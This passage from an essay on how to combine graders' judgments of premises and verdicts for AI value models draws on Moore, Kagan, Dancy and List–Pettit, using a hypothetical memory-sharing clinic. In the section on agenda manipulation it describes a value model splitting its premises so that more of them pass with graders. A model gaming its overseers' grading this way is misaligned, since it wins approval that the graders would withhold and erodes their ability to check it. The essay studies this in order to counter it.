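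Kahneman chose six traits, including responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions about each, such as how many jobs the recruit had held and how often he saw his friends. Interviewers had to score each trait from 1 to 5 before going on to the next. They hated this, and one complained that Kahneman was turning them into robots. So once they had scored all six traits, he let them close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier, and give one overall score from 1 to 5.

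A few months later the army collected ratings of the soldiers from their commanding officers. As Kahneman recalled in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the sum of the six trait scores predicted these ratings much better than the old impressions had, though far from perfectly. To his surprise, the closed-eyes score did just as well as the sum. He gave the two equal weight in the final formula.

Equal accuracy doesn't by itself show that the overall score added information. Suppose that the sum and the overall score each correlate *r* with later performance, and correlate *c* with each other. If both are put on the same scale, their average has a correlation with performance of

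*r* × √(2 / (1 + *c*))

If *r* is 0.30 and *c* is 0.9, the average reaches only 0.31, because the overall score mostly repeats the information in the trait scores. If *c* is 0.5, the average reaches 0.35. The holistic judgment is useful to the extent that it is accurate and differs from the trait scores.

An overall judgment often isn't accurate enough. In 2013, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues reviewed studies of hiring and found that formulas predicted job performance over 50 percent better than experts who combined the same kinds of information in their heads. Dawes's biopsy example supports the same conclusion. The army result therefore shows only that a late overall judgment can sometimes be useful.

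In 2019 Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony turned the idea into the *mediating assessments protocol*, a procedure for large decisions such as whether to buy a company. The people in charge first agree on a list of things to assess. Each is then assessed on the evidence, as independently of the others as possible. The group looks at the whole set of scores only after every assessment is complete, and then makes a final judgment, which doesn't have to follow a formula. They based the protocol largely on research on job interviews.

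Kass wrote that people sense the wrong in cloning "immediately and without argument". That reaction is more like the first impressions the Israeli army abandoned than the closed-eyes score, which the interviewer gave only after gathering the facts and scoring six traits. Someone who still thought cloning was wrong after reading the commission's whole report and grading its premises would have a better claim to be heard.

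Even then, nobody could check that person's judgment the way the army checked its interviewers, against commanding officers' reports of how soldiers had performed. If a cloned child grew up happy, that would bear on the factual premises but wouldn't show whether her parents had been right to make her. Asking people again in twenty years wouldn't show it either, because those who changed their minds might have learned something or only got used to the idea. So there is no measured correlation to use in working out how much weight a holistic judgment about values should have.

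### When graders accept the premises and reject the verdict

Suppose graders accept all six premises about the memory-sharing clinic. The total is +2, so the operation is permissible under the scheme. The clinic then shows them the whole argument and asks for an overall judgment, and 70 percent say the operation should not go ahead. The designer of the scheme can overrule them, look for an omitted consideration, or count the rejection as another consideration.

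Overruling people who reject the option but can't explain why keeps the scheme simple and stops a prejudice from blocking something harmless. It makes sense if the designer can trace the rejection to something that shouldn't count. For example, the rejection might disappear when the description leaves out the details of brain surgery, which would suggest that people were squeamish about the surgery and didn't object to shared memories. But overruling people just because they can't explain themselves assumes that the list of premises is complete, and nobody usually knows whether it is when the option is unprecedented.

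The designer could instead treat the rejection as a sign that something is missing. They could ask people for their reasons, but people may invent them. A better method is to change the option one feature at a time and see when the rejection goes away. If only 25 percent object once the sharing is reversible, permanence probably matters in a way the consent premise doesn't capture. Removing one feature from the whole can expose a problem that checking each feature alone would miss. Someone might then propose a new premise about consent after the operation, and new graders could assess it.

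This search may find nothing even when something is wrong, as Kass would expect. The designer then has to decide how much weight, if any, to give an unexplained rejection, and that choice can decide the case. If the clinic subtracts twice the share of people who object, the total falls to +0.6 and the operation remains permissible. If it subtracts four times that share, the total is −0.8 and the clinic must refuse. The clinic also risks counting the consent problem twice, because some people will object for that reason and the total already includes a 5-point deduction for it. A rule like this would once have counted against interracial couples.

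Looking for the reason behind an unexplained rejection seems the best place to start, because it can improve the argument without assuming that either the premises or the graders are right. The search needs a deadline, or a majority could block any option indefinitely just by disliking it. The commission's sunset clause is a reasonable model. A rejection could delay an option for a few years while people look for the reason. The delay would then end unless they had found one or had a good case for extending it.

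How long to wait should depend on how much harm the delay would do. Couples who want to share their memories can keep talking to each other in the meantime, while an operation that turned out to be a mistake would be permanent. If the option were a treatment for a fatal disease, patients would die during the wait, so an objection that nobody could explain should carry much less weight.

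## Thought experiments in which a whole is worth more or less than its parts

Someone who accepts every premise about the memory-sharing clinic and still rejects the operation may be perfectly consistent. Suppose people score just two of the operation's features, on an invented scale where leaving the couple as they are counts as 0. Closeness alone, from a version of the sharing that the couple can end whenever they like, scores +3. Permanence alone, as in an irreversible operation that does nothing for the relationship, scores −1. These add up to +2. But the same people might score closeness and permanence together at −6, because neither partner could ever have a private memory again. The interaction is the difference between the score for both together and the sum of the separate scores:

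−6 − (3 − 1) = −8

The people scored each feature correctly, yet their scores add up to approval of an operation they would refuse. Kass thought revulsion could detect something like this in cloning, but the case for interactions doesn't depend on revulsion. Philosophers have used thought experiments to make that case for more than a century.

### Moore and the beautiful object

In the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) warned readers not to assume that a whole is worth the sum of its parts. An *organic unity* is a whole whose value differs from that sum. Moore's example is a person looking at something beautiful.

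1. Being conscious of a beautiful object has great value.
2. The same object has little value, or none, if nobody is conscious of it.
3. Consciousness is present whenever anyone is aware of anything, and being aware of something dull may have hardly any value.
4. So the value of the object plus the value of consciousness falls far short of the value of the two together.

Moore was also certain that two bad things can form a whole much worse than the badness of each added together.

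He insisted that the parts don't change in value. He wrote that anyone who thinks each part must share in the value of the whole might as well conclude that each of two stones is two because together they are two. On this view, closeness is still worth +3 after the operation, and the −8 belongs to the combination. Graders who learned the value of closeness from marriages and friendships are right about that value, but they can't work out the total from it alone.

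A sceptic can answer that Moore left out a part. If enjoyment is what matters, the viewer's enjoyment accounts for the extra value, and a sum that includes it gives the right total. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* also casts doubt on the principle. It's harder to find a missing part in an example that Heathwood (2013) uses to introduce the topic in *Organic Unities*. Many people would rather have a life that starts badly and ends well than one with the same good and bad days in the opposite order. Yet a life consists of nothing more than its days, so on the simplest view its value is the sum of theirs, and the two lives would be equally good.

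Moore's argument shows that true premises about parts don't by themselves establish a verdict about the whole, but it doesn't show how often, or by how much, adding up the parts gives the wrong value. Step 1 also relies on a judgment of the whole. People can make that judgment with confidence because they have looked at beautiful things, whereas nobody has been through the operation.

### Kagan and the drowned cousins

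Graders who want to know how much permanence matters might look for two familiar cases that differ only in permanence. Philosophers use the same method. James Rachels's comparison of killing with letting die (1975) is a classic example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*.

1. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and doesn't save him.
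2. The cases are alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
3. Smith behaves no worse than Jones.
4. So killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and if most killings are worse, other factors must explain it.

Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The Additive Fallacy*, accepted that people may be right about Smith and Jones but objected to the step from 3 to 4. That step assumes that a factor which matters at all will make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. This would be true if the moral status of an act were a sum to which each factor contributed a fixed amount. Kagan asked why the factors should add instead of multiplying or combining in some other way. He also pointed out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that someone could describe another pair of cases in which the killing seems far worse. By the same reasoning, that pair would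 prove that killing is worse.

The following invented rule fits both pairs. Killing scores 10 for badness, however burdensome it would have been for the killer to hold back. Letting someone die scores 10 minus the burden of a rescue. Jones could have lifted the boy out with no burden to himself, so he scores 10, the same as Smith. If a rescue would have put a burden of 6 on a bystander, letting die scores 4 and killing still scores 10. Under this rule, killing is worse than letting die whenever a rescue would be a burden, which it wasn't in the bath case.

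Kagan's objection leaves open whether killing is worse, but it shows that people can't infer a factor's weight from one pair of cases and apply it everywhere, even if they judged that pair correctly. This matters a good deal when the party defending a verdict chooses the pair. A value model defending the clinic could present two tattoos of a design the wearer has loved for thirty years, one permanent and one that washes off. Many graders would judge them about equally good and conclude that permanence hardly matters. They would reconsider if both tattoos showed the name of someone the wearer had just met.

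### Dancy and reasons that change sides

Moore thought that a part keeps its value wherever it appears. Jonathan Dancy denies the corresponding claim about reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he explains his *holism about reasons*, the view that a feature that favours an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against acting.

Dancy's first example is about perception rather than morality. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But suppose someone has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. For this person, the fact that something looks red is a reason to believe it is blue. It no longer supports "red" at all, so it isn't just a weak reason for "red" that a stronger reason outweighs.

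1. Reasons for belief can change direction with the context, and so can ordinary reasons for action. That something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it in protest against a bad law.
2. Nobody can say with any confidence which reasons are the moral ones, so it would be strange if moral reasons worked in a completely different way.
3. So a feature that makes one act morally better can make another worse.
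4. So moral judgment doesn't depend on having principles that state how each feature always counts.

The last claim is a form of *moral particularism*. It goes well beyond step 3, and most of the replies are directed against it. But step 3 alone is a problem for the scheme, because it means graders can misjudge a feature in the new case even if they judged it correctly in every familiar one.

The clinic's numbers fit this description too. Closeness raises the total from 0 to +3 if the sharing is reversible, but lowers it from −1 to −6 if the sharing is permanent. Dancy could say that closeness counts for the reversible operation and against the permanent one. Moore could say that closeness is worth +3 in both, and that the permanent operation also has an interaction of −8. They would agree on the total of −6, so the clinic doesn't have to decide between them. But they would read the benefit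 premise, "Greater closeness is good for partners who want it," differently. Moore could accept it as true everywhere, whereas Dancy might accept it for marriages and friendships but not for shared memories.

In the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dancy says that experience has some use. A feature that mattered before might well matter again, so people should check whether it does, but they can't infer that it must. He is more dismissive of trying to work out what a feature contributes by imagining that nothing else matters. He compares this to measuring a footballer's contribution to a win by asking what would have happened with no other players on the field. Graders who each see only one premise are in a rather similar position.

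### Replies that keep the premises fixed

Crisp objects in *Ethics without reasons?* (2007) that Dancy's examples aren't about the reasons that ultimately matter. He thinks it hard to deny that causing suffering to a creature that can't reason always counts against an act. Illegality may count for an act in one case and against it in another because a law matters only for the sake of something else, which always counts the same way. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), Cullity discusses a middle position, weak particularism, which holds that only some considerations can vary in this way.

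If Crisp is right, the model should replace closeness with whatever makes closeness good, such as companionship. The moral premise would then be safer, but the factual premise would be much harder to grade. For example, it is unclear whether two people who remember all the same things would still be company for each other, since being together might feel more like being alone.

W. D. Ross defended fixed reasons long before Dancy attacked them. In 1930 he proposed a list of *prima facie duties*, such as keeping promises, showing gratitude and not harming people. Each always counts in the same direction, but another duty can outweigh it. An unjust act that would save Holland from flooding is still worse for being unjust, though it may be the right thing to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that Ross didn't think it useful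 to look for exceptionless principles about what to do overall, and thought people have to judge that case by case.

If Ross is right, the scheme could keep its moral premises but would lose its rule for combining them. Graders could establish from kidney donation and sterilisation that irreversible choices need stronger consent, and be confident that this still counts when the choice is about shared memories. But they would have no formula for how much it counts, so someone would have to make the final judgment by considering everything together. That judgment would still be better informed than a first reaction.

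Dancy doubts even Ross's fixed duties. He asks whether someone who has promised not to keep their next three promises is given any reason to keep the next promise by having made it.

### Principles that include their exceptions

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that whether a consideration counts for or against an act could vary in a regular way, which principles could then state. Kant arguably held a similar view about happiness. On his view, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. In the clinic's case, the principle might be that closeness counts in favour of an operation if the partners can end it, and against the operation if they can't.

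Their positive argument is that a wise person can judge reliably in a full range of new situations, and that this would be hard to explain unless only a finite number of considerations mattered and a finite number of other features changed the force of those considerations in regular ways. They conclude that a wise person must have at least an implicit grasp of principles that cover the exceptions.

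Dancy replies that the exceptions keep coming. A promise is a reason to act unless the promised act is immoral, unless somebody extracted the promise by threats, and so on, with "no obvious stopping point". He says even a finished list would only guarantee that it contained a reason, without being one itself. A guarantee would be enough for graders, so this second objection matters less to them. But they need to know that the list is finished, and people usually add an exception after meeting a case that requires it.

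Philosophers have also suggested principles that don't list their exceptions. Richard Holton proposes that "lying is wrong" contains a tacit clause, roughly "and that's it", meaning that no other principle supersedes this one given the facts. Graders could safely accept a premise with such a clause. But the argument would then need another premise, that nothing about shared memories makes another principle supersede this one, and that premise is harder to judge.

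Some critics of McKeever and Ridge reject the claim about wise people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one alternative, in which moral wisdom is a wide-ranging skill that can still fail in utterly novel circumstances. If that is right, wise people's reliability in ordinary new cases gives little support to principles for unprecedented ones.

### A pattern that people can learn

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) describes someone who thinks an act is wrong because it breaks a promise, then right because breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, then wrong again because many more people died as a result. Each new fact can reverse the judgment, but people follow such changes without much trouble. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) sets out the argument that Jackson, Pettit and Smith build on abilities like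 this.

1. People learn moral concepts from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply those concepts correctly to new cases.
3. The best explanation is that the examples have something in common which people have picked up.
4. So moral concepts follow a pattern in the non-moral facts, even if it is very complicated and nobody can state it.

The pattern may be a long list of alternatives. Wittgenstein thought that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that all games could still share the property of having at least one feature from a list.

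Tsu defends the particularists here, arguing that if the pattern is short and clear, it's puzzling that nobody has written it down, and if it's very complicated, someone needs to explain how people learn it. The demand is fair, though people learn to recognise faces and grammatical sentences without being able to explain how.

The argument is more useful to a value model than to its graders. With enough judgments, a model might learn the pattern, if there is a learnable one, including all its interactions, and give the right verdict on a new option. But graders need premises they can read, and an unstated pattern doesn't provide any. Step 2 also concerns new cases that resemble the old ones to some degree. Two patterns can fit every past judgment and still give different verdicts on the next one, as in the *Deep Value Benchmark* experiment.

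### When it is safe to add

Decision analysts have a practical interest in this question, because they score options such as airport sites for clients who have to choose one. In their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out conditions under which a client can use a sum of separate values:

*v*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *v*₁(*x*₁) + … + *v*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the option's levels on each feature, and each *v*ᵢ scores one feature separately, with its weight included. If there are at least three features and nothing is uncertain, the main condition for using a sum is *mutual preferential independence*, which means that how people trade some features off against each other doesn't depend on the levels of the rest. In Denver, for example, the amount of stopping power that people would give up for milder wounds had to be the same however dangerous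 the bullet was to bystanders. Given some technical assumptions, a sum can then rank all the options correctly. With only two features, the sum needs a further condition.

Because the condition concerns rankings, it allows some wholes that don't look like sums. A rectangle's area is its length times its width, but the logarithm of the area is the sum of the logarithms of the length and width, so adding those logarithms still ranks rectangles correctly by area. This partly answers Kagan's question about multiplication. No change of scale helps with the clinic, though, because closeness would need a positive score to put +3 above 0 and a negative score to put −6 below −1.

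When outcomes are uncertain, Keeney and Raiffa require a stronger condition, *additive independence*. People must care only about the probability of each level of each feature, not about which levels occur together. A pair of coin tosses can test this condition.

- With the first coin, heads brings both closeness and permanence, and tails brings neither.
- With the second coin, heads brings closeness alone, and tails brings permanence alone.

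Both coins give a 50 percent chance of closeness and a 50 percent chance of permanence, so anyone whose values add should be indifferent between them. If people would average the clinic's scores over risks, the first coin is worth (−6 + 0)/2 = −3 and the second is worth (3 − 1)/2 = +1. For anyone who strongly prefers the second coin, adding the values of the two features is the wrong way to combine them. The test can reveal an interaction that nobody has put into words, but people still have to imagine having both features at once.

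### Writing the interaction in as a premise

The obvious repair is to give the interaction its own premise: closeness that the partners can never end is 8 points worse than the separate scores suggest. Let *c* be 1 if the operation brings closeness and 0 if not, and let *p* do the same for permanence. Then

total = 3*c* − *p* − 8*cp*

This gives the right answer in all four cases. With enough terms of this kind, a formula can match any set of values for the combinations, so interactions never prevent us from writing the argument out as premises.

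In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) considers the view, which he attributes to Kant, that happiness makes things better if a person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Brown argues that this apparent counterexample to adding up the values of parts counts overlapping parts twice. Divided properly, "virtuous and happy" consists of "virtuous" and "either not virtuous or happy". The values of parts like these can add up to the value Kant gives each whole. Brown concludes that whether value adds up matters only when some of the parts could exist on their own.

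His result shows that a sum can be correct even when its parts are hard to judge. The same method would divide the clinic's operation into "the partners are close" and "either the partners are not close or the change is permanent". The second part covers strangers, unhappy couples and people with permanently shared minds, and nobody could say from experience what it is worth. Graders need premises about situations they can recognise, and such premises may interact.

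There can be a great many of them. The table assumes that an option either has each feature or doesn't.

| Features | Pairs to check | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |

With *n* features there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ combinations, so ten features give 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations. If five graders each spent ten minutes on every item, the pairs would take 37.5 hours of work in total and the combinations about 853.

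Grading pairs of features isn't always enough. The doubt about whether either partner could still consent separately to surgery arose only when the sharing was complete, mutual, first-hand and permanent. A clinic could grade all 45 pairs correctly and still miss that doubt, because it involves one of the 210 possible groups of four. To value an option with all ten features, the clinic would need the ten separate scores and up to 1,013 interactions. Asking people only about the combination it proposes would be much less work, but they would be making a holistic judgment of something nobody has experienced.

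In practice, most interactions are probably close to zero. Permanence doesn't become worse, for example, because the clinic is in Leeds. But somebody still has to decide which interactions to leave out, and wrongly leaving one out is the same error as omitting any other consideration.

### Interactions that people have already seen

People know of unhappy marriages in countries without divorce, and of secrets that friends later wished they hadn't told each other. Graders could use these cases to assess the premise that closeness gets worse when nobody can end it. They might not agree on −8 for the interaction, but the separate scores add up to +2, so anything worse than −2 would overturn the approval.

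Graders can't learn about the surgery problem from marriage, because however long two people have been married, each still knows whose fear of hospitals is whose. Before the first operation, nobody has remembered someone else's fear as their own, so graders have no case from which to learn how this affects consent. A principle that lists its exceptions wouldn't include this one unless somebody had imagined it.

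Trials can make some new interactions familiar. If engineers could build a reversible version, volunteers might share all their memories for a month and then report how it affected their decisions. This would test complete, mutual and first-hand sharing in combination, which is a large part of what the clinic needs to know. But a reversible trial can't test the half of the 1,024 combinations that include permanence, because the volunteers would know throughout that the sharing was going to end.

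## Panels that accept every premise and reject the conclusion

A panel can accept every premise in a value model and still reject the verdict that follows from them, even if the list of premises is complete, the combination rule is right, and every panel member is consistent. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts where several judges decide a case together. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) argued that coherent judges don't guarantee a coherent body of law, because the judges may disagree about what makes the law coherent.

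### Three judges and a contract

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use an example from Kornhauser and Sager's later work in which a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

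Each judge applies the law correctly to their own findings. Under *premise voting*, the court votes on the contract and the breach, then applies the law to the results, so the defendant is liable. Under *conclusion voting*, the judges vote only on liability, and the defendant is not liable. This conflict is the *discursive dilemma*. It arises because only Judge 3 belongs to both the majority that finds a contract and the majority that finds a breach.

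A panel can accept every premise by majority vote even when all its members reject the conclusion. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device, perhaps a guard against electrocution. Each would agree if convinced that the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable, but each doubts a different one of these. Every premise therefore passes by two votes to one, though all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

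### The same conflict at the clinic

The memory-sharing clinic allows the operation if a weighted sum is above zero, and this rule can produce the same result. Suppose three graders accept the weights but disagree about which entries belong in the sum.

| | Closeness (+4) | Liberty (+3) | Consent problem (−5) | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | Yes | −1 | Refuse |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes | −2 | Refuse |
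| Chloe | Yes | Yes | Yes | +2 | Allow |
| Majority on each entry | Yes | Yes | Yes | +2 | Allow |

Developers train value models largely on people's overall preferences, a process that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes as an implicit social choice. A perfect model of these three people would predict that most of them want the clinic to refuse, but the entries that most of them accept lead to approval. The last step of the scheme compares the model's verdict with the result of the grades, so it would show a mismatch even though nobody had made a mistake.

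Graders may therefore reject a verdict without noticing anything missing from the premises. In an earlier example, the clinic's premises all passed, yet 70 percent of graders rejected the operation. This could happen if 35 percent rejected the closeness entry, another 35 percent rejected the liberty entry, and the remaining 30 percent accepted everything. Each entry would still have at least 65 percent support. Before looking for a missing premise, the clinic should check whether the people who reject the verdict also reject a premise. This requires the same people to grade all the premises, but the scheme gives each grader only one item.

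### The impossibility result

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They set three conditions on any method of turning individual judgments into group judgments:

- It works for every combination of judgments that consistent people might hold (*universal domain*).
- It gives no grader special weight (*anonymity*).
- It treats all propositions alike, so the group's judgment on each depends only on people's judgments of that proposition, and in the same way for all of them (*systematicity*).

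They also require the group's judgments to be as rational as each member's. The group must accept each proposition or its negation, never contradict itself, and accept whatever follows from what it has accepted. The theorem is that no method can meet all these requirements when two or more people judge two premises, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

A case with three graders shows why. Suppose they vote on premises P and Q as the judges did. Then P, Q and "P and Q are not both true" have two supporters each. A method that treats all graders alike and all propositions alike can depend only on the number of supporters, so it must accept all three propositions or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction. Rejecting them means accepting "not P", "not Q" and "P and Q are both true", which is also a contradiction.

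Letting graders report numbers doesn't generally avoid the problem. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) prove a similar result for quantities. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. Multiplying the median estimates of the first two gives a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion.

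The gap can be much larger with probabilities. Suppose three graders give two independent premises probabilities of 90 and 30 percent, 30 and 90 percent, and 90 and 90 percent. The median for each premise is 90 percent, which implies an 81 percent chance that both are true. But multiplying each grader's own two probabilities gives 27, 27 and 81 percent, with a median of 27 percent.

Averaging does avoid the conflict in the clinic's table. If the clinic multiplies each weight by the share of graders who accept the entry, the total is

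4 × 2/3 + 3 × 2/3 − 5 = −1/3

which is also the average of the graders' own totals. The two always match when the rule is a sum with weights that everyone accepts. They needn't match if graders disagree about the weights, or if an entry counts only when two premises are both true. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, as Dietrich and List point out. A grader who thinks closeness is 50 percent likely, but finds the others too optimistic, can pull the average down by reporting zero.

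### Which procedure is right more often

*Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) compares the two procedures by how often they reach the correct answer. This assumes that there is a correct answer, which some philosophers would deny for moral premises. *Democracy and Argument*, a shorter version of the paper, sets out the model, in which each voter has the same chance of judging each premise correctly, voters make independent errors, and a voter accepts the conclusion only if they accept both premises.

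Take 11 graders who are each right about each premise with probability 0.7, and a conclusion that holds only if both premises do.

1. The chance that exactly *k* of the 11 are right about a premise is C(11, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 11. Adding this up for *k* from 6 to 11 gives a 0.922 chance that the majority is right.
2. Suppose both premises are true. Premise voting accepts the conclusion if the majority is right both times, which has probability 0.922 × 0.922 = 0.85. A single grader accepts the conclusion with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the chance that at least six of 11 do so is 0.47.
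3. Suppose only one premise is true. Premise voting wrongly accepts the conclusion if the majority is right about the true premise and wrong about the false one, which has probability 0.922 × 0.078 = 0.072. A single grader makes this mistake with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the chance that at least six do is 0.015.

| Premises that are true | Premise voting accepts | Conclusion voting accepts | Correct answer |
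|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 85% | 47% | Accept |
| Only one | 7.2% | 1.5% | Refuse |
| Neither | 0.6% | 0.02% | Refuse |

Adding graders would make conclusion voting worse at recognising a good option. Each grader accepts a true conclusion only 49 percent of the time, so a larger panel is more likely to have a majority against it. With 101 graders, the chance that a majority accepts it falls from 47 percent to about 42. With two premises, adding graders helps only if they are right about each premise more than 70.7 percent of the time, because 0.707 squared is one half. With six premises, the threshold is about 89 percent.

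Suppose each premise has an independent 50 percent chance of being true. Out of 1,000 options, premise voting wrongly allows about 38 and wrongly refuses about 38. Conclusion voting wrongly allows 7 and wrongly refuses 132. Premise voting is right 92 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for conclusion voting. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that conclusion voting can be right more often when panels are small, graders are less competent and the premises are rarely true. For these 11 graders, that happens when each premise has less than about a 26 percent chance of being true.

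Wrongly allowing an irreversible option is usually worse than wrongly refusing it, unless refusing it is irreversible too. In the example, conclusion voting prevents 30 wrong approvals but adds 94 wrong refusals, so it is the better choice if a wrong approval is more than about three times as bad as a wrong refusal.

The clinic could also make premise voting stricter by requiring at least seven of the 11 graders to accept each premise. The panel would then accept 62 percent of conclusions whose premises are both true and 1.7 percent of those with only one true premise. This is almost as safe as conclusion voting and lets the panel approve considerably more good options.

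Premise voting has another advantage when people want the panel to be right about the reasons as well as the verdict. Whenever a majority of the panel is right about both premises, a majority is also right about each one, so premise voting always does at least as well as conclusion voting by this standard. Here it gets both premises right 85 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for conclusion voting. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) also favour premise-based voting in a more general version of the model. The reasons matter if developers reuse the grades. A panel might correctly refuse an operation after rejecting a true premise and accepting a false one, but both mistakes would carry over to the next case.

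The model leaves out the main reason someone like Kass would give for conclusion voting. Its voters know only what they think of the two premises. If real graders notice something about the whole option that no premise mentions, only a vote on the verdict can reflect it. The assumption of independent errors is also hard to defend for language models used as graders, since they often share training data, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points out.

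### Choosing the premises to get the verdict

Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, describes a central bank chair who wants his board to conclude that prices will rise, although he knows that most members disagree. He takes that question off the agenda and has the board vote instead on whether the economy will grow and whether growth would bring inflation. One member accepts both claims, another expects growth but doesn't think it would bring inflation, and the third thinks growth would bring inflation but doesn't expect growth. Both claims pass by two votes to one, and together they imply that prices will rise.

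A value model that writes its own premises is in the chair's position. Suppose 70 percent of graders would reject the premise "Couples who have had counselling can validly consent to sharing their memories." The model could split it into two premises: counselled couples understand the operation, and anyone who understands a permanent change can validly consent to it. If half the objectors reject only the first and half reject only the second, each premise gets 65 percent support. If the model split the claim into ten premises and the objectors were divided evenly among them, each premise would get 93 percent. If developers reward the model for premises that pass, training could favour this kind of splitting even if the model has no intent to deceive.

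Splitting can also make a claim harder to pass. In an example from Bovens and Rabinowicz, a group has to judge "(A or B) and (C or D)". Most members reject each of A, B, C and D, but most accept "A or B" and most accept "C or D". The group rejects the whole claim if it votes on the four parts separately and accepts it if it votes on the two pairs. Similarly, 40 percent of graders might think the operation would make couples closer, and a different 40 percent might think it would end their arguments. Neither claim would pass alone, but 80 percent would accept that the operation would do one or the other. A model could win approval by splitting claims joined by "and" and leaving claims joined by "or" whole.

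No voting rule fully solves this. Dietrich shows that when there is more than one question, a rule can ensure that changing the list of questions never reverses a group judgment, stated or implied, only by following one person's views or by giving the same outcome whatever anyone thinks. The clinic can still make manipulation harder by having someone else split the same verdict into premises and asking a second panel to grade them. If the two lists lead to opposite results, the clinic shouldn't rely on either until it knows why.

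### Deliberation, supermajorities and other responses

Graders could discuss the case before they vote. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that they don't have to reach full agreement for the majority's judgments to be consistent. It's enough that they could stand in a line so that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. With an odd number of graders, the person in the middle then agrees with the majority on every proposition. Since that person's judgments are consistent, the majority's are too.

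Ana, Ben and Chloe can't form such a line. If a discussion persuaded Ben that couples would grow closer, both procedures would allow the operation. If it persuaded him to drop liberty instead, both would refuse it. Deliberation can therefore end the conflict without showing which answer is right. List and Pettit are also cautious about whether it brings people closer together. Deliberation makes graders' errors less independent, and graders may learn from it which verdict a premise supports. Discussing each premise separately, with the verdict withheld, would reduce that last risk.

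Withholding the verdict also makes it harder for graders to vote strategically. Judge 1 believes there was a contract but no breach, so the defendant shouldn't be liable. Under premise voting, the judge can get that result by falsely voting that there was no contract, because that premise then fails by two votes to one. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List find that premise voting is more open to this than conclusion voting. They also find that if voters care only about the outcome, the two procedures lead to the same results in equilibrium, when nobody can do better by voting differently. Premise voting would then lose its advantage in accuracy.

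A supermajority rule also avoids contradictions. If a panel votes on *k* propositions, including the conclusion, and accepts only those with more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes, it can't contradict itself. With three propositions, each needs more than two thirds of the votes, so fewer than a third of the graders reject each one. Those three groups together can't include every grader, so at least one grader accepts all three propositions. That grader is consistent, so the propositions must be consistent with each other.

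The drawback is that the panel often reaches no decision. With six premises and a verdict, each proposition would need more than six sevenths of the votes, or at least ten of 11 graders. Even if graders were right 95 percent of the time, six true premises would all pass only about 52 percent of the time. List and Pettit warn that a group that needs this much agreement may be unable to get anything done.

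A panel that avoids contradicting itself can still reach a verdict most of its members reject. When the example claim was split into ten parts, each part had 93 percent support, enough to pass the threshold for ten premises and a conclusion (10/11, or about 91 percent). The panel would therefore have to accept the original claim, which 70 percent of its members reject. To guarantee that most members accept all ten parts, each part would need more than 95 percent support.

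A supermajority rule can also make the clinic less cautious. If seven of 11 graders accept the consent problem but the rule requires eight, the clinic drops the −5 for that problem and the total rises from +2 to +7. The clinic should require strong support for entries that favour the operation and much less for entries that count against it.

The panel could also keep its verdict and give up a premise. List and Pettit note that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. Someone who is sure permanent memory-sharing is wrong might decide the liberty premise was too broad. This is reasonable if the panel has better grounds for its verdict than for the premise, but that is hard to establish for an option nobody has experienced.

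A group can also give one person the power to settle such conflicts. In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) propose that judges discuss whether to decide by premises or by conclusions and then take a "metavote". The judges would consider factors such as how serious the consequences are and whether the outcome or the reasons matter more. But judges who already know what each method would produce may vote for whichever one gives the outcome they want. The clinic should therefore choose its procedure before anyone grades a premise, considering how much worse it would be to operate wrongly than to refuse wrongly.

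## Physics debates in which no one could find the faulty step

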